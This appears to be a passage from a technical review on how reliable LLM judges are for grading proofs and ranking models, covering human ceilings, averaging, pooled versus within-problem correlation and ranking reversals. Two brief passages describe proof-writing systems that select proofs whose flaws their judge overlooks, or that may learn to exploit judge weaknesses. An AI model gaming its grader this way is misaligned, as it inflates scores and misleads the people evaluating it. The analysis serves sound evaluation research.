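To test the method, Cumlin split the raters of several datasets into two panels. The squared ceiling from one panel should match the correlation between the two panels. On one set of speech recordings, the squared ceiling was 0.798 and the correlation was 0.801. On another speech set, an existing method gave a reliability of 0.72, but two separate panels correlated at only 0.30, probably because the same ratings appeared on both sides of the method's comparison.

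### Why one human is not the ceiling

A human grader also falls short of the ceiling, because each grader adds noise. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) uses scores from 80 trained raters of second-language speech. For fluency, the average of all 80 raters has a reliability of 0.979, which puts the ceiling at 0.99. A single rater's reliability is only 0.371, so a typical rater should correlate with that average at √(0.371 × 0.979), or 0.60. The measured correlation was 0.62. A language-model judge with a correlation of 0.75 would beat the typical rater but still be far from the ceiling.

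Comparing a judge's correlation with averaged human scores to the correlation between individual humans can mislead, because the average is much less noisy than one person's scores. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), a judge's rank correlation with the average of 16 experts was 0.715, while pairs of experts correlated at only 0.158 on average. By the Spearman–Brown formula, which is only approximate for rank correlations, the 16-expert average has a reliability of about 0.75. A typical expert should then correlate with such an average at about 0.34, and a perfect judge at 0.87. The judge still does better than the typical expert, but the gap is smaller than the one between 0.715 and 0.158.

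A perfect judge could also agree with a human grader more than two human graders agree with each other, because only the human would make errors. Agreement between humans is therefore not an upper limit for a judge, although *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian university entrance exams, treats it as one. It calls the kappa of 0.82 between its two reviewers the practical ceiling for its judge, which reached 0.69 with one reviewer and 0.64 with the other.

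The pass/fail grades of the Open Proof Corpus make this easy to calculate. Dekoninck and colleagues had two people grade about 10 per cent of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4 per cent of these. If each grader errs independently with probability *p*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$(1-p)^2 + p^2 = 0.904$$

This gives an error rate of 5 per cent, so a perfect judge would agree with a single grader 95 per cent of the time. GPT-5 agreed with the human labels 90.8 per cent of the time, which implies that its error rate was also about 5 per cent.

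Both error rates are probably too low. Most of the disagreements arose because one grader had overlooked an error. When one grader misses a flaw, another is more likely than average to miss it too, and their shared mistake counts as agreement.

Human graders sometimes agree so closely that noise in their scores can't explain a language-model grader's poor agreement with them. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators scored 300 model responses, and their pairwise correlations averaged 0.967.

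### Agreement on olympiad proofs

Ospanov and colleagues measured human agreement on the full scale from 0 to 7. Their benchmark, Trojan-Bench, has 48 human-made solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They started from correct solutions, chose a random target grade for each, and inserted errors that should lower the grade to that target under the marking scheme. Logical gaps were the most common errors, followed by misapplied theorems. Two experts independently graded all 48 solutions using the reference solution and marking scheme, then discussed their disagreements and agreed on one grade for each solution.

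Ospanov and colleagues tested 20 models as judges against these agreed grades. The table compares the two experts' independent grades with the best result any model achieved on each measure when given the same materials.

| Measure | Two experts | Best judge |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Pearson's *r* | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.62 | 1.23 |
| Within one point | 85% | 73% |
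| Same grade | 58% | 41% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest kappa and correlation, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest error and the most grades within one point. The 41 per cent is DeepSeek-V3.2's average over single runs. The other results come from averaging 16 runs. Without the reference solution and marking scheme, no model's kappa exceeded 0.53.

The judges had an easier test than the experts, because they were compared with an agreed grade while the experts were compared with each other. Noise in the human grades also cannot explain the judges' results, because if 0.89 is the reliability of one expert, a perfect judge would correlate with that expert at 0.94, and probably higher with the agreed grades.

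The experts' quadratic kappa of 0.76 is hard to reconcile with their *r* of 0.89 and almost no offset. The judges' results imply that the agreed grades have a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. If each expert's grades were spread that widely, the kappa would be about 0.89. The published kappa may come from a different calculation, such as an average over problems. If so, the gap between 0.76 and 0.69 understates the experts' lead.

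The sample is small. Even if the 48 solutions were independent, the 95 per cent interval for *r* would be about 0.81 to 0.94 for the experts and 0.55 to 0.83 for the best judge. With only six problems, the real uncertainty is larger. The errors are also artificial, each designed to match a deduction in the marking scheme, so experts using that scheme may agree on them more easily than on errors that models make themselves. The newest models tested date from April 2026, and later ones may have narrowed the gap.

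GPT-5 matched human graders on the Open Proof Corpus but not here, where its correlation was at most 0.68. Two differences between the tasks could explain this. Graders of the corpus only mark each proof correct or incorrect, and the errors in those proofs were made by the models that wrote them, whereas the errors here were planted in otherwise sound solutions.

Experts agree less on research-level mathematics. For *IMProofBench* (2025), several evaluators graded answers to 18 questions for overall progress on a scale from 0 to 3. They gave the same grade in 56.2 per cent of 144 comparisons, with a kappa of 0.40. They were within one point in 89.6 per cent, but that is a loose standard on a four-point scale. Some disagreements arose because the second grader did not know that a cited theorem existed and so marked the solution wrong. The main graders knew their own questions better, so the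 benchmark's actual grades may be more reliable than these figures suggest.

For many proof datasets, graders settle such disagreements before the grades are published. For ProofBench, Ma and colleagues had two experts grade more than 40 per cent of the solutions. When the grades differed by more than one point, the experts discussed them until they agreed. This corrects many oversights, but the published grades don't show how much the experts originally disagreed.

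The graders could also consult an AI-generated judgment, which might pull human grades towards a judge's. Dekoninck and colleagues checked for a similar effect after they began showing graders a list of possible flaws written by o4-mini. The graders' agreement with o4-mini's verdicts did not change significantly.

Some disputes are about what counts as a complete proof. Grayzel gave GPT-5.5 a sample of proofs where all three judges had disagreed with the human verdict, without revealing either side's decision. It agreed with the judges 45 per cent of the time. Its decisions often depended on a technical point, such as whether a solver may cite a classical theorem without proving it. Another model's verdict cannot show that the human grade was wrong, and Grayzel concludes only that most of these disputes are not clear-cut mistakes by the judges.

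### Two reliable panels that disagree

Reliability shows that graders are measuring something consistently, but not that they are measuring the right thing (validity). SummEval illustrates this difference because a second panel of five crowdworkers rated the same 1,600 summaries under the same instructions.

Narayanan compared one judge, the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, with both panels. Across the four qualities, the model's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.43 to 0.61 but with the crowdworkers' at 0.03 to 0.07. Noise in the crowd ratings cannot explain this gap, because the crowd averages have a reliability of 0.82 to 0.83, which would allow a correlation of up to about 0.91. A single crowdworker correlates with the average of the other four at 0.61 to 0.63.

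The experts' average ratings predict the crowd's ratings no better than the judge does, with correlations of 0.01 to 0.07, so a weak judge does not explain the judge's low correlation with the crowd either. Narayanan also tried six sizes of the same model, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. From the smallest to the largest, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowd never exceeded 0.06.

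To find out what each panel was responding to, Narayanan used eta squared, the share of the variation in scores that lies between groups. For groups *g* with $n_g$ items and mean score $\bar{x}_g$, it is

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_g n_g(\bar{x}_g - \bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

In the table of 12 grades from the first section, the three models' human averages lie 1, 0.25 and 0.75 points from the overall mean. The numerator is 4 × (1 + 0.0625 + 0.5625) = 6.5 and the denominator is 99, so differences between models account for 7 per cent of the variation. Differences between problems account for 81/99, or 82 per cent, of the variation in the same grades.

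In SummEval, 16 systems each summarised the same 100 articles, so the scores can be grouped by system or by article. The ranges below cover the four qualities.

| Scores | Share between systems | Share between articles |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.18–0.34 | 0.05–0.23 |
| Crowdworkers | 0.01 | 0.11–0.16 |
| Judge | 0.32–0.45 | 0.13–0.18 |
| Expected by chance | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The chance values come from shuffling the group labels 2,000 times. The crowdworkers' ratings varied with the article but did not distinguish between the systems any better than chance, so they are useless for ranking summarisation systems despite their high reliability.

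Eta squared can be low even when the scores are valid, because the systems may be equally good or the sample too small. In the 12-grade example, shuffling the model labels would give the three models an average share of the variance of 18 per cent, well above the actual 7 per cent, even if every human grade were correct. A high value does not prove validity either, because a judge that rewarded only length would also separate systems that write summaries of different lengths. Adjusting for length lowers the judge's average share only from 0.395 to 0.369, so length does not explain most of its result here. The judge's share is higher than the experts' 0.265, but that does not make it a better grader.

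Eta squared also cannot show why the panels disagree. Only the experts had a second round, in which they saw one another's scores, so the cause could be the procedure, the people or both. Narayanan looked for other datasets to repeat the analysis on, but of the 13 examined, only SummEval had the separate panels and individual ratings needed to compare single items. None of the 13 consists of graded proofs.

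## From single grades to model averages

How closely a judge's average scores follow the human averages depends on the size of its errors on single solutions, the number of problems and how far apart the graded models are.

### The parts of a judge's error

Write $x_{mp}$ for the human score of graded model *m* on problem *p*, and $y_{mp}$ for the judge's score. The judge's score is the human score plus three kinds of error:

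$$y_{mp} = x_{mp} + c + \delta_m + \varepsilon_{mp}$$

The common offset *c* is the same for every solution. The model-specific offset $\delta_m$ is any extra leniency or harshness towards model *m*'s solutions, and it averages zero over the models. The item error $\varepsilon_{mp}$ is the remainder, which averages zero for each model over many problems.

In the table of 12 grades from the first section, *c* is 1 and all three model-specific offsets are 0. The judge's scores for A's four solutions differ from the human's by −2, +1, 0 and +5, so the item errors are −3, 0, −1 and +4.

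An offset in grading doesn't change the ranking of models if it is the same for all of them, which requires the same judge to grade every model. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored proofs 0.34 points higher out of 7 than Gemini 3.1 Pro, using the same solutions and marking schemes. If Gemini 2.5 Pro graded model A and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded model B, this difference would raise A's score by 0.34 points relative to B's. The paper therefore uses the same judges for every model.

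### How averaging shrinks item errors

Averaging over *n* problems gives

$$\bar{y}_m = \bar{x}_m + c + \delta_m + \bar{\varepsilon}_m$$

Suppose the item errors are independent and each has standard deviation *e*. The variances of independent errors add, so the sum of *n* errors has variance $ne^2$. Dividing the sum by *n* divides its variance by $n^2$, giving $e^2/n$. The error in a model's average therefore has standard deviation $e/\sqrt{n}$. If *e* is 2 points, this is 0.37 points over 30 problems, and halving it takes 120 problems.

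Let *S* be the standard deviation of the models' average human scores. If there are no model-specific offsets, the covariance between the human and judge averages is $S^2$, and the variance of the judge's averages is $S^2 + e^2/n$. The model-level correlation is then approximately

$$r \approx \frac{S^2}{S\sqrt{S^2 + e^2/n}} = \frac{S}{\sqrt{S^2 + e^2/n}}$$

The table shows the result for a judge with an item error of 2 points. Six problems make up one olympiad.

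| Spread of model averages, *S* | 6 problems | 30 problems | 120 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 points | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 1.2 points | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

With 30 problems, the same judge has a correlation of 0.96 when the models are far apart and 0.63 when they are close together. A high correlation on a mix of weak and strong models therefore doesn't guarantee that the judge can rank several strong models.

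Averaging can even lower the correlation. Suppose single human grades have a standard deviation of 2.5 points and the item error is 2. The item-level correlation is then 2.5/√(2.5² + 2²), or 0.78, which is higher than the 0.63 for closely matched models. Averaging reduces both the errors and the differences that the judge has to detect. The model-level correlation is higher only if *S* exceeds the standard deviation of single grades divided by √*n*, which here is 0.46 points.

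The perfect model-level correlation in the 12-grade example resulted from how the numbers were chosen. The example has an item error of 2.61 points, an *S* of 0.74 and only four problems, so the formula gives an expected correlation of 0.49. At that spread, raising it to 0.95 would take about 117 problems.

When comparing two models, the error in the difference between their averages is more useful than a correlation. Both averages contain errors, so the error in their difference has a standard deviation of $e\sqrt{2/n}$. For *e* = 2 and *n* = 30, this is 0.52 points, or 7.4 percentage points on a benchmark that reports the share of available marks.

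### What the formula assumes

The most important assumption is that the judge has no model-specific offsets. If the offsets have a standard deviation of *D* and are unrelated to the models' quality, the denominator becomes $\sqrt{S^2 + D^2 + e^2/n}$. Adding problems shrinks only the last term. With *S* = 1.2 and *D* = 0.5, the correlation cannot exceed 0.92, however many problems the benchmark has. Large offsets can also reverse a ranking.

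Such an offset can be large, as with a proof-writing system built by Yichen Huang and Lin Yang and described in *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). The system revises each proof until its internal judge accepts it. On 28 of 30 hard problems, it produced a proof that the judge scored 7 out of 7 five times in a row. That amounts to at least 93 per cent of the marks, but the human experts in the study by Luong and colleagues gave the system 24.8 per cent. The system had selected proofs whose faults its judge overlooked, so repeating the judgment did not help.

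The formula also assumes that errors on different problems are independent. One common violation is harmless. If the judge misunderstands a problem and deducts two points from every model's answer, all the averages fall by the same amount. Errors that recur in one model's answers are harmful because they shift that model's average relative to the others.

A third assumption, that errors are unrelated to the human score, cannot hold exactly on a bounded scale. Any error a judge makes on a perfect proof lowers its score, and any error on a worthless one raises it, so the averages of strong and weak models move closer together. If the differences between models all shrink by the same proportion, the correlation stays the same.

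Finally, the formula treats the human averages on these particular problems as the target. Errors by human graders also average out, so the highest possible agreement rises with the number of problems. With a human error of one point per grade and a true spread of 1.2 points, a perfect judge would reach a correlation of about 0.99 over 30 problems. Even perfect human grades on 30 problems would cover only a sample of what a model can do.

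Besides adding problems, a developer can try to reduce *e* by running the judge several times. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* tested this on 90 human-graded proofs. In a single run, a small open-weight Nemotron model gave about eight of the proofs a grade far from the human one, and the authors considered a single run unusable. Averaging repeated runs made the judge as good as a published grading method, but the correlation with human grades passed 0.8 only when they added judges from another model family. As with a human panel, averaging doesn't correct the error when the judge misses the same flaw every time.

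### ProofAutoGrader and the 14 models

The best-known model-level result for proofs comes from IMO-Bench, a set of olympiad benchmarks that Luong and colleagues published in November 2025. Its proof-writing part, IMO-ProofBench, which is separate from Ma and colleagues' ProofBench, has 30 basic and 30 advanced problems. Of the advanced problems, 18 are new, six are altered from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and six are from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The judge, ProofAutoGrader, is Gemini 2.5 Pro given the four-score prompt from the first section, plus a reference solution and guidelines for each problem.

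Fourteen publicly known models each attempted all 60 problems. Human experts graded the 840 solutions, and ProofAutoGrader then graded them too. The correlation between each model's average grade from ProofAutoGrader and its average from the human experts was 0.96 on the basic set and 0.93 on the advanced set. Each correlation is based on 14 pairs of averages, and each average covers 30 problems.

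With so few pairs, sampling error alone gives 95 per cent intervals of about 0.88 to 0.99 for the basic set and 0.79 to 0.98 for the advanced set. The intervals assume that the models are a random sample, but they are not, because several come from the same developer.

In the published human scores, the averages of the 14 models have a standard deviation of 1.64 points on the basic set and 1.16 on the advanced set. If all the judge's error were item error, the formula would give values for *e* of 2.6 and 2.5 points from the correlations of 0.96 and 0.93. The judge could therefore be equally accurate on both sets, and the correlation could be lower on the advanced set because the models' averages are closer together.

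Much of the advanced spread comes from one model. The version of Google's Gemini Deep Think that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 olympiad scored 65.7 per cent, and the next best of the 14 models scored 37.6 per cent. Without Deep Think, *S* falls from 1.16 to 0.71 points. o3, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored between 17.6 and 20.5 per cent, a range of only 0.2 points out of 7. A correlation of 0.93 over all 14 models is almost no evidence of whether the judge can put these four in the right order.

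Luong and colleagues also tested the judge on 170 internal systems built while preparing for the olympiad, and the correlation on the advanced problems was 0.87. Chance is a smaller concern with this many systems, although many of them were probably related. A narrower spread could explain the drop, since *S* would only have to be about 0.8 points if the error in the averages were the same as before. The judge may also have favoured some systems over others, and these explanations cannot be separated using the correlation alone.

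### The same benchmark at the level of single grades

IMO-GradingBench, another part of IMO-Bench, tests judges on single solutions. It contains 1,000 human-graded solutions to the advanced problems, and Grayzel drew his samples from it. Judges sort each solution into one of four categories: correct (a human grade of 7), almost (4 to 6), partial (1 to 3) or incorrect (0). For the mean absolute error, these categories count as 7, 6, 1 and 0 points, respectively. Even a judge that always chose the right category would have an error of 0.27 points, because the human grades include values between these four scores.

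The best judge that Luong and colleagues tested on IMO-GradingBench, o3, put 54 per cent of the solutions in the right category. They give two reasons for the contrast between this result and ProofAutoGrader's correlation of 0.93. The judges on IMO-GradingBench saw only the problem and the solution, while ProofAutoGrader also receives a reference solution and guidelines. The correlation also uses scores averaged over 30 problems.

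Later tests help to separate the two. Dang and colleagues ran ProofAutoGrader with its reference material on the same 1,000 solutions, as did Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *Hyperagents*.

| Judge | Reference material | Right category | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofAutoGrader, run by Dang and colleagues | Yes | 59.4% | 1.23 points |
| ProofAutoGrader, run by Zhang and colleagues | Yes | 56.1% | 1.25 points |
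| o3 | No | 54.0% | 1.41 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | No | 52.5% | 1.44 points |
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | No | 50.2% | 1.29 points |
| o4-mini | No | 47.3% | 1.76 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 44.3% | 2.11 points |

In the run by Dang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 15 percentage points higher with the reference material but still puts about two in five solutions in the wrong category. Missing context therefore explains part of the contrast. The rest comes from averaging and from the change of measure, since a share of exact matches and a correlation are not on the same scale.

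Grayzel ran three open-weight judges on all 1,000 solutions. With a reference solution, individual judges reached item-level rank correlations of up to 0.74 with the human grades, and the median of the three judges' scores correlated at 0.77. These judges differ from ProofAutoGrader and did not receive the problem-specific guidelines, but their results suggest that item-level correlation on this material is well below 0.93.

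The 0.93 correlation describes the averages of 14 models, but it is easy to mistake for an item-level result. Dang and colleagues, for example, quote it and write that the judge's "ratings correlate strongly with human judgments", which a reader would naturally take to mean ratings of single proofs. Luong and colleagues recommend using the judge alongside human checking when individual grades have to be accurate. They found that it sometimes missed high-level logical errors and sometimes punished correct but unconventional solutions.

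### Which errors cancel

Many of ProofAutoGrader's category errors have little effect on an average. On the 840 solutions by the 14 models, its most common mistake was to confuse incorrect and partial solutions, which may differ by only one point. When Dang and colleagues merged these two categories on IMO-GradingBench, the share of solutions placed in the right category rose from 59.4 to 73.5 per cent.

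The errors also follow a pattern. Zhang and colleagues, who improved ProofAutoGrader using agents that rewrite their own code, found that the original version tends to grade intermediate solutions at the ends of the scale. Of 162 solutions that humans rated almost correct, it rated 98 correct, 27 incorrect and only 13 almost correct. Of 238 that humans rated partial, it rated 137 incorrect and only 47 partial.

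These errors go in opposite directions, so they partly cancel in a model's average, but how much they cancel depends on the model. They raise the average of a model that often writes nearly complete proofs and lower the average of one that often makes only a little progress. This exaggerates the gap between the two models without changing their order.

The improved judge identified 43 almost-correct and 72 partial solutions. Its overall accuracy rose from 56.1 to 60.1 per cent, but its mean absolute error fell only from 1.25 to 1.23 points. An improvement that matters to someone reading single grades may therefore make little difference to a leaderboard.

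Larger errors are more worrying. In the run by Dang and colleagues, ProofAutoGrader gave 6 or 7 points to 31.7 per cent of the solutions that humans had given 5 or less, but failed only 6.2 per cent of those that humans had given 6 or 7. A model that writes many convincing but flawed proofs would benefit from this imbalance on every problem, so averaging over more problems would not remove its advantage.

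Dang and colleagues compared expert and automatic scores for their own proof-writing system, in which one model proposes, criticises and revises proofs. Olympiad medallists, problem writers and mathematicians graded one full run of the system using Gemini 2.5 Pro and another using Gemini 3 Pro, without seeing the automatic scores. The expert and automatic scores were highly consistent, which is reassuring about that system but adds only two model averages to the evidence.

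The same paper reports a gap of 15 percentage points, or about one point out of 7, between expert and automatic scores for Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold). Even with an error of 2.5 points per problem, chance would shift an average over 30 problems by only about 0.46 points, so a model-specific offset is the more likely explanation. Dang and colleagues suggest treating such gaps as possible signs that a system has learned to exploit weaknesses in judges.

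Small differences between strong systems are now common on this benchmark. Under ProofAutoGrader, Dang and colleagues' system scored 87.6 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 85.7 per cent with Claude 4.6 Opus. The difference is 0.13 points per problem, a quarter of the standard deviation expected from an item error of 2 points. Errors may be smaller when most proofs are complete, but 30 problems are too few to show which is better.

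### When pooled correlation rewards knowledge of difficulty

An item-level correlation can also be misleadingly high. Researchers usually calculate a pooled correlation, over all problems and models together. Some problems are harder than others, so giving low scores to solutions of hard problems raises a judge's correlation, even if the judge cannot identify the best of those solutions.

As an extreme case, suppose a judge gives every solution in the 12-grade table the average human score for its problem: 6.67 on problem 1, 2.67 on problem 2, 0.67 on problem 3 and 0 on problem 4. Differences between problems make up 82 per cent of the variation in the human grades, so this judge's pooled correlation is √0.82, or 0.90. Yet it gives models A, B and C the same score on every problem, so it cannot rank them or choose between two solutions to the same problem.

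To separate the two kinds of agreement, write each score as the average for its problem plus a deviation from that average:

$$x_{mp} = \bar{x}_p + u_{mp}, \qquad y_{mp} = \bar{y}_p + v_{mp}$$

The correlation between the problem averages is the between-problem correlation, $r_B$. The correlation between the deviations *u* and *v* is the within-problem correlation, $r_W$. Let $B_x$ and $B_y$ be the shares of human and judge variance that lie between problems. If every problem has the same number of solutions, the pooled correlation is exactly

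$$r = r_B\sqrt{B_xB_y} + r_W\sqrt{(1-B_x)(1-B_y)}$$

The judge that scores by difficulty alone has $r_B$ = 1 and no deviations, so its entire correlation comes from the left-hand term. For the generous judge from the section on single grades, the pooled correlation is 0.95 and the within-problem correlation is 0.78. For the erratic judge, both are 0.51, because its scores vary so little from problem to problem that pooling does not raise the correlation.

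Problem difficulty does not affect the ranking of model averages when every model attempts the same problems, because it raises or lowers all the averages equally. But it can raise the pooled correlation, so a high pooled correlation is weak evidence about rankings as well as about the choice between solutions. On IMO-GradingBench, a grader could gain some correlation just by tracking difficulty, since Luong and colleagues report that correct and almost-correct solutions are rarer on harder problems.

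### Choosing the best of four answers

The difference between pooled and within-problem correlation matters most in best-of-*n* selection, where a system generates several answers to one question and uses a judge to pick one. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this difference on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four comparable answers, three from Llama 3.3 70B and one from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its scores with stored reference scores.

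The pooled correlation was 0.47, but the correlation within prompts was only 0.27. Differences between prompts made up 74 per cent of the variance in the judge's scores and 81 per cent in the reference scores. In the decomposition, about 0.41 of the 0.47 therefore comes from agreement about prompts and only 0.06 from agreement about which answer is better.

To measure what this means for selection, Landesberg used recovery, the share of the possible gain over a random choice that the judge achieves:

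$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{judge's choice} - \text{random choice}}{\text{best choice} - \text{random choice}}$$

Each term is an average reference score. GPT-5's recovery was 21 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 18.9 to 23.3. It picked the best of four answers 31.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for random choice.

Recovery equals the within-prompt correlation in the idealised case where judge and reference scores within a prompt follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. If both scores are measured in standard deviations from their means, an answer with a judge score of $s$ has an expected reference score of $\rho s$. The highest of four judge scores averages about 1.03, so the chosen answer has an expected reference score of about $1.03\rho$. The best answer has an expected reference score of about 1.03, so the ratio of the chosen answer's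 expected score to the best answer's is $\rho$.

This would give GPT-5 a recovery of 27 per cent. Landesberg attributes the shortfall mainly to ties. The judge could use 101 scores but used only about 20. It gave equal scores to 67 per cent of the pairs of answers to the same prompt, compared with 16 per cent for the reference scores. For 99 per cent of prompts, the judge gave its top score to more than one answer, so the final choice was partly random.

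Landesberg also tested five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Pooled *r* | Within-prompt *r* | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Every judge has a lower within-prompt correlation than pooled correlation, and recovery is always within six percentage points of the idealised prediction. A high pooled correlation can reflect good performance within prompts, as it does for GPT-5.2.

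The choice of answers to grade can inflate all these measures. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, GPT-5's pooled correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21 to 67 per cent, but its ability to choose among the four comparable answers did not change. Including a very weak model in a proof benchmark inflates the measures in the same way, because it widens the spread of quality.

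The reference scores are probably not human grades. Landesberg took them from an earlier project without recalculating them. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) appear to describe that project in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, and they report that their reference labels came from GPT-5, the same version that served as the judge in the later study. The decomposition holds whatever the source, but the figures cannot be read as agreement with people.

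The earlier paper also shows that results can be very different for averages. Landesberg and Narayan compared five models or model settings on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts. After they corrected a cheap judge's scores using reference labels for 5 per cent of the data, the scores ranked 99 per cent of model pairs correctly. The averages covered thousands of prompts, whereas best-of-four selection requires the judge to choose correctly on each prompt.

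The gap between pooled and within-prompt correlations is smaller for mathematics problems than for chatbot prompts. In a further test, Landesberg used 512 problems, each with 32 solutions labelled correct or incorrect. Only 30 per cent of the variance in the labels lay between problems, and the correlation was 0.38 when pooled and 0.30 within problems. Recovery was still only 30 per cent. Because the labels record correctness, the result does not depend on another judge's taste, but they include no partial credit of the kind that proof graders give.

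### Comparing answers directly

If ties hide differences that a judge can detect, asking it to compare two answers directly should reveal them. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs, again with GPT-5. Ties fell from 60 to 4 per cent, and recovery in choosing the better of two answers rose from 21 to 61 per cent. Among the 3,662 pairs that were tied on separate scores but not in the reference, direct comparison almost always produced a decision, with an accuracy of 78.5 per cent. The judge could therefore distinguish between many answers that it had scored equally.

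The 61 per cent is somewhat inflated, since 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer. The improvement also did not carry over to a stricter test with four answers, in which the judge compared all six possible pairs. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 26 per cent of the possible gain with separate scores but only 12 per cent with comparisons, which used 2.4 times as many tokens. In a pilot with GPT-5 on 40 prompts, recovery was 80 per cent with separate scores and 69 per cent with comparisons. Both samples are small, but the results do not support assuming that a method that works for two answers will also work for four.

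## When a change of judge changes the ranking of models

Averaging over many problems removes a judge's random errors, but it doesn't remove extra leniency towards one model. Whether that leniency spoils the ranking depends on how far apart the models really are. As before, $\delta_m$ is the judge's extra leniency towards model *m*. Over enough problems for the item errors to average out, the difference between the judge's averages for models B and C is

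$$\bar{y}_B - \bar{y}_C = (\bar{x}_B - \bar{x}_C) - (\delta_C - \delta_B)$$

If humans score B higher, the judge puts the two in the same order only when

$$\delta_C - \delta_B < \bar{x}_B - \bar{x}_C$$

The difference between the two models' offsets must be smaller than the true gap between them.

In the table of 12 grades, humans put B 0.5 points ahead of C, and the judge adds one point to every average. Suppose a second judge grades the same proofs and adds 1.0 to the human averages for A and B but 1.6 to the average for C. Its averages are 4.5 for A, 3.25 for B and 3.35 for C, so C overtakes B.

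Adding problems makes this wrong order more likely. If the second judge's item errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, it ranks C above B about 58 per cent of the time over 30 problems, 65 per cent over 120 and 97 per cent over 3,000.

The reversal has little effect on Pearson's *r*, which is 0.94 between the human averages and the second judge's averages because A is well ahead under both graders. Kendall's tau is 0.33.

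### Equal treatment, unequal offsets

A judge can have different offsets for two models without recognising or favouring either. With pass/fail grades, this does no harm. Let $p_m$ be the share of model *m*'s proofs that humans pass, *f* the share of failed proofs that the judge passes, and *g* the share of good proofs that it fails. The judge then passes a share

$$q_m = (1-g)p_m + f(1-p_m) = f + (1-f-g)p_m$$

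If *f* and *g* are the same for every model and add up to less than 1, $q_m$ rises with $p_m$ and the ranking stays the same. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that this kind of constancy is enough to determine the ranking when there are two score levels, but not when there are three or more.

A judge might grade every 0 and every 7 correctly but give 7 to proofs worth 4. Say model P always writes proofs worth 4, while model Q writes perfect proofs 60 per cent of the time and proofs worth 0 otherwise. Human graders give P an average of 4 and Q an average of 4.2, whereas the judge gives them 7 and 4.2, which reverses their ranking. The judge's offset is 3 points for P and 0 for Q, even though it applies the same rule to both models. ProofAutoGrader makes this kind of mistake when it rates almost-correct solutions as correct.

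### Judges that rank well despite many errors

The offsets are often small enough in practice. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 48 judges rank 63 systems. Forty of the judges came from prompting ten language models in four ways each, and the other eight were reward models, which are trained to produce a single quality score. Each judge scored every system's answers to 500 instructions, and the paper compared the resulting rankings with the one from human votes on Chatbot Arena.

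The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B, reached a tau of 0.83, meaning it ordered about 91 per cent of the pairs of systems as humans did. The tenth-best judge reached 0.78. Some reward models with 8 billion parameters ranked systems as well as far larger language models. How well a judge chose the better of two answers did not reliably predict how well it ranked systems.

Part of the explanation is that many judges exaggerate the differences between systems. When voters preferred the stronger of two systems about 80 per cent of the time, Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer it more than 90 per cent of the time. This widens the gap but leaves the same system ahead, and the judges that exaggerated more also tended to rank systems better (*r* = 0.55).

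Offsets for particular systems, by contrast, distorted the rankings. Most judges overrated Athene-70B, often by enough to rank it first. They underrated GPT-4-0613, which was 27th in the human ranking but had a median rank of 38 among the judges. The more a judge's offsets varied between systems, the worse it tended to rank them (*r* = −0.56). Some of that correlation is expected because the offsets and the correct ranking are both calculated using the same human votes.

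Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, found similarly high correlations with 18 systems. On one set of prompts, GPT-4o's average scores correlated with the Chatbot Arena ranking at a Spearman's $\rho$ of 0.96 and a tau of 0.87. They also ordered 12 judges twice, once by accuracy on single choices and once by how well they ranked the systems. The two orders differed substantially, even on the same answers.

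The way a developer combines the scores can matter as much as the judge. When Llama 3.1 70B judged answers to another set of prompts, Gao and colleagues got a $\rho$ of 0.56 by averaging its scores and 0.88 by counting only which of two answers to a prompt scored higher. Weaker judges gave most answers nearly the same score, so the averages hardly differed, but comparing answers within each prompt preserved the small differences.

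In both studies, the human ranking came from different prompts than the ones the judges graded, so neither study could compare individual verdicts and rankings on the same answers.

### A preregistered test

Han and Kim (2026) made that comparison in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, using 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles between nine systems in 33 pairings. In each battle, a user made a request, received answers from two anonymous systems and voted for one of them. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses, prompt and analysis code before collecting the verdicts for the main test.

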